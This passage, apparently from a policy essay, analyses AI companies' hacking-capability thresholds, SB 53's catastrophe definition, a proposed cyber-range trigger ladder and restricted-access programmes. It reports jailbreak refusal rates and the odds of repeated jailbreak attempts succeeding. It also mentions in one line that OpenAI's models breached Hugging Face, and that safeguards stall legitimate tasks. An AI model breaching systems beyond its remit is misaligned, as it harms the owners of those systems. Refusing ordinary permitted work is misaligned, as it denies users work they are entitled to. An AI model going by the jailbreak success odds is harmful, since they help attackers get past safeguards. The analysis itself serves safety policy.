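*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon applied its rule to one of its own models. Nova 2.0 Lite did better than an earlier Amazon model on capture-the-flag tasks, mostly the easy ones. Amazon's testers also tried it on simulated company networks, first working alone, then with extra information, and finally as an assistant to a person. They concluded that the model would not materially help moderately skilled people find and exploit new high-value vulnerabilities. A model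 that made attacks on old, unpatched flaws ten times cheaper could pass the same test. Outside organisations reviewed Amazon's work on biological weapons and automated research, but Krishna and colleagues name no outside reviewer for hacking.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy listed sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but set no threshold for them, and described the exact threshold and safeguards as not yet clear. Anterola and colleagues found that version 3.0, from February 2026, had dropped the category. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, and version 3.4 still has no threshold for hacking.

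However, this is true only of that policy. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's law, has tiers for hacking ability. Anterola and colleagues contrast OpenAI, which classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards, with Anthropic, which had no formal threshold for Mythos Preview to cross. Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders. Without a threshold, its decision was less predictable and harder for outsiders to check, but not necessarily less cautious.

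OpenAI's thresholds may change soon. After its models breached Hugging Face, the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. In September, it still used the 2025 definition of Critical when it placed GPT-6 Astra at that level.

Some other companies have thresholds that cover scale or price more directly. Jackson and colleagues list one from Meta for widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud, which applies if a model can run whole scams for much less than they cost on the black market. Magic, a smaller AI company, has one for a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find zero-days. Both are closer to the economic argument about cheap attacks, although Magic's is about experts.

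Jackson and colleagues criticise company thresholds in general for relying on capability tests or narrow scenarios with little connection to evidence about real attacks. The companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that thresholds for hacking can be hard to set and evaluate.

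### One severe incident or many small ones

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A destructive computer worm like NotPetya could cause such an incident.

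The same loss spread over many victims might not count. Suppose criminals use a model to break into 40,000 small businesses over a year, in separate attacks that each cost the victim $50,000. The total loss is $2 billion, but no single incident comes near the trigger. The outcome is less clear if one criminal uses one exploit against all 40,000 in a night, because that could be counted as one incident or as 40,000.

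The gap could be large. Anterola and colleagues' phishing estimate of $19.2 billion a year implies about 1.9 million extra successful attacks. They stress that most of the harm they estimate comes from small events that would never meet the legal definition. The gap would remain even if the true figures were a tenth as large.

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and doesn't require that it come from a single incident. To reach even $200 billion, AI would have to add harm equal to 40% of the estimated yearly cost of all cybercrime. OpenAI also says that the risks it tracks most closely must cause harm that people feel immediately or cannot remedy, a description that fits thousands of small thefts over several years poorly. The wording of the High threshold can cover ordinary attacks at scale, but the harm that justifies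 the rule is far larger than most estimates of what those attacks would add.

One reply is that ordinary policing, security practice and insurance should deal with small harms. OpenAI and Anthropic take a similar position. OpenAI says its other safety work covers lesser harms, and that a high threshold ensures the worst risks get enough attention. Anthropic limits its safety policy to dangers such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves much of the rest to its rules for customers.

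Companies have a good reason to treat the two kinds of harm differently. People can respond to losses that rise gradually. Insurers can demand better security, police can pursue the most active groups, and an AI company can tighten its safeguards. A catastrophe may leave no time for any of this. A low threshold would also cover nearly every model that is good at programming, and the safeguards would hinder people trying to repair software.

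But a gradual response works only if somebody notices the losses, and neither insurance claims nor global estimates of cybercrime would reliably reveal them. Police are also unlikely to spend much time on one $10,000 theft by somebody abroad. The case for a gradual response is weakest for open-weight models, because developers can't tighten the safeguards on a model that people have already downloaded.

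### A ladder of triggers

Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum standard, which companies could exceed but not fall below. It has three rungs:

1. The model can complete a whole attack on a cyber range.
2. It can find vulnerabilities in real software by itself.
3. It can break into hardened targets by itself, from start to finish.

The first rung tests the model on the cyber range "The Last Ones", with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, a fixed set-up and a number of attempts announced in advance. If the model's completion rate were distinguishable from zero, the company would have to add safeguards. Anterola and colleagues chose zero as the boundary because any other number, such as 5%, would be harder to defend. They also see the first success as a real change in ability, because no model had completed the range before 2026.

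To keep one lucky run from deciding the result, they apply the rule to the lower end of a confidence interval, calculated by the exact Clopper–Pearson method. For a 95% interval, the lower end is the success rate at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of doing at least as well as it did. If the model succeeded once in n attempts, that rate p satisfies:

1 − (1 − p)^n = 0.025

For ten attempts, p is about 0.25%, and for 100 it is about 0.025%. It keeps shrinking as the number of attempts grows but is always above zero, because a model with no chance of success could never have succeeded. The rule is therefore equivalent to checking whether the model succeeded at least once, so one lucky run can still decide the result.

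The number of attempts matters more than the confidence interval. A model with a true success rate of 1% would have about a 10% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts, and a 63% chance in 100. If a company announces the number in advance, testers can't keep going until they get the result they want, but the company could still choose a small number. If a model failed all ten attempts, that would be weak reassurance, because the upper end of the confidence interval for its success rate would be 31%.

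The confidence interval would affect the result if a rule required its lower end to be above 5%. A model would then need three successes in ten attempts. GPT-5.5 would meet this threshold with the three completions that AISI eventually reported, but not with the two in its first account, so a single run can change the result under such a rule. But a safety rule may reasonably treat one success as enough, without a confidence interval, because a false alarm could do less harm than a missed danger.

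Anterola and colleagues count GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview as the first models to pass the first rung. Kimi K3 completed the range once in ten attempts, and it would also pass if that run stayed within the token budget. But its weights are already public, so the rule would apply too late.

AI systems have also reached the second rung for open-source software. Anterola and colleagues cite as evidence TitanCA, a multi-agent system that has found 203 confirmed zero-days. They suggest measuring this rung with CyberGym, although the strongest models now score close to its maximum. GPT-6 Astra's success on the Zero Energy range is some evidence that AI systems have reached the third rung, though nobody was defending that range.

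Even the first rung is too high to catch most of the harm from ordinary attacks. Anterola and colleagues themselves estimate that an AI that never completed the range would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year. Catching that harm would require a lower rung, perhaps based on how much a model reduces the cost of phishing or of exploiting known flaws.

No authority could currently enforce the ladder. Outsiders could repeat the range tests, but SB 53 penalises a company only for breaking its own published rules, not for missing a shared standard.

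### What restricted access can achieve

A company that finds a model too dangerous for general release can still offer it to selected customers. Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and is open to anyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards sort hacking-related requests into those to allow, monitor or block.

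OpenAI started a trusted-access programme when it classified GPT-5.5 as High. It first gave a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's advanced hacking abilities, and planned to extend access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Other customers get a version that refuses more requests. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

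A trick that works 8.5% of the time would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, so a persistent attacker is more likely to get caught. These measures are particularly useful against high-volume attacks, which need thousands of requests to go through without interruption.

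Anterola and colleagues estimate that keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require a restricted programme to cut misuse to about 1.5% of what unrestricted public access would allow. Nobody has published evidence that an existing programme achieves this. To find out, auditors would need to know how often impostors pass identity checks, criminals take over approved accounts, and users get around the safeguards.

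Restrictions also affect honest users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. The public version might refuse to test the code of the small firm that makes the dental software, and the firm might not qualify for the restricted version. A criminal could meanwhile use an open-weight model that doesn't refuse such requests.

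Open-weight releases also limit how long restricting a model is useful. Restricting Mythos 5 gave defenders about five months before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. This head start may be longer for writing exploits, which those tests did not cover.

As strong open-weight models become available, each company can argue that its own release adds little risk, even if the total risk is high. Anthropic's policy allows such arguments about marginal risk, but the company must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparisons with competitors, its board and an oversight trust must also approve the risk report.

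Restricting the strongest models also does little to stop attackers who don't need them. In nearly all of Anthropic's published misuse cases, the attackers used models that ordinary customers can buy.
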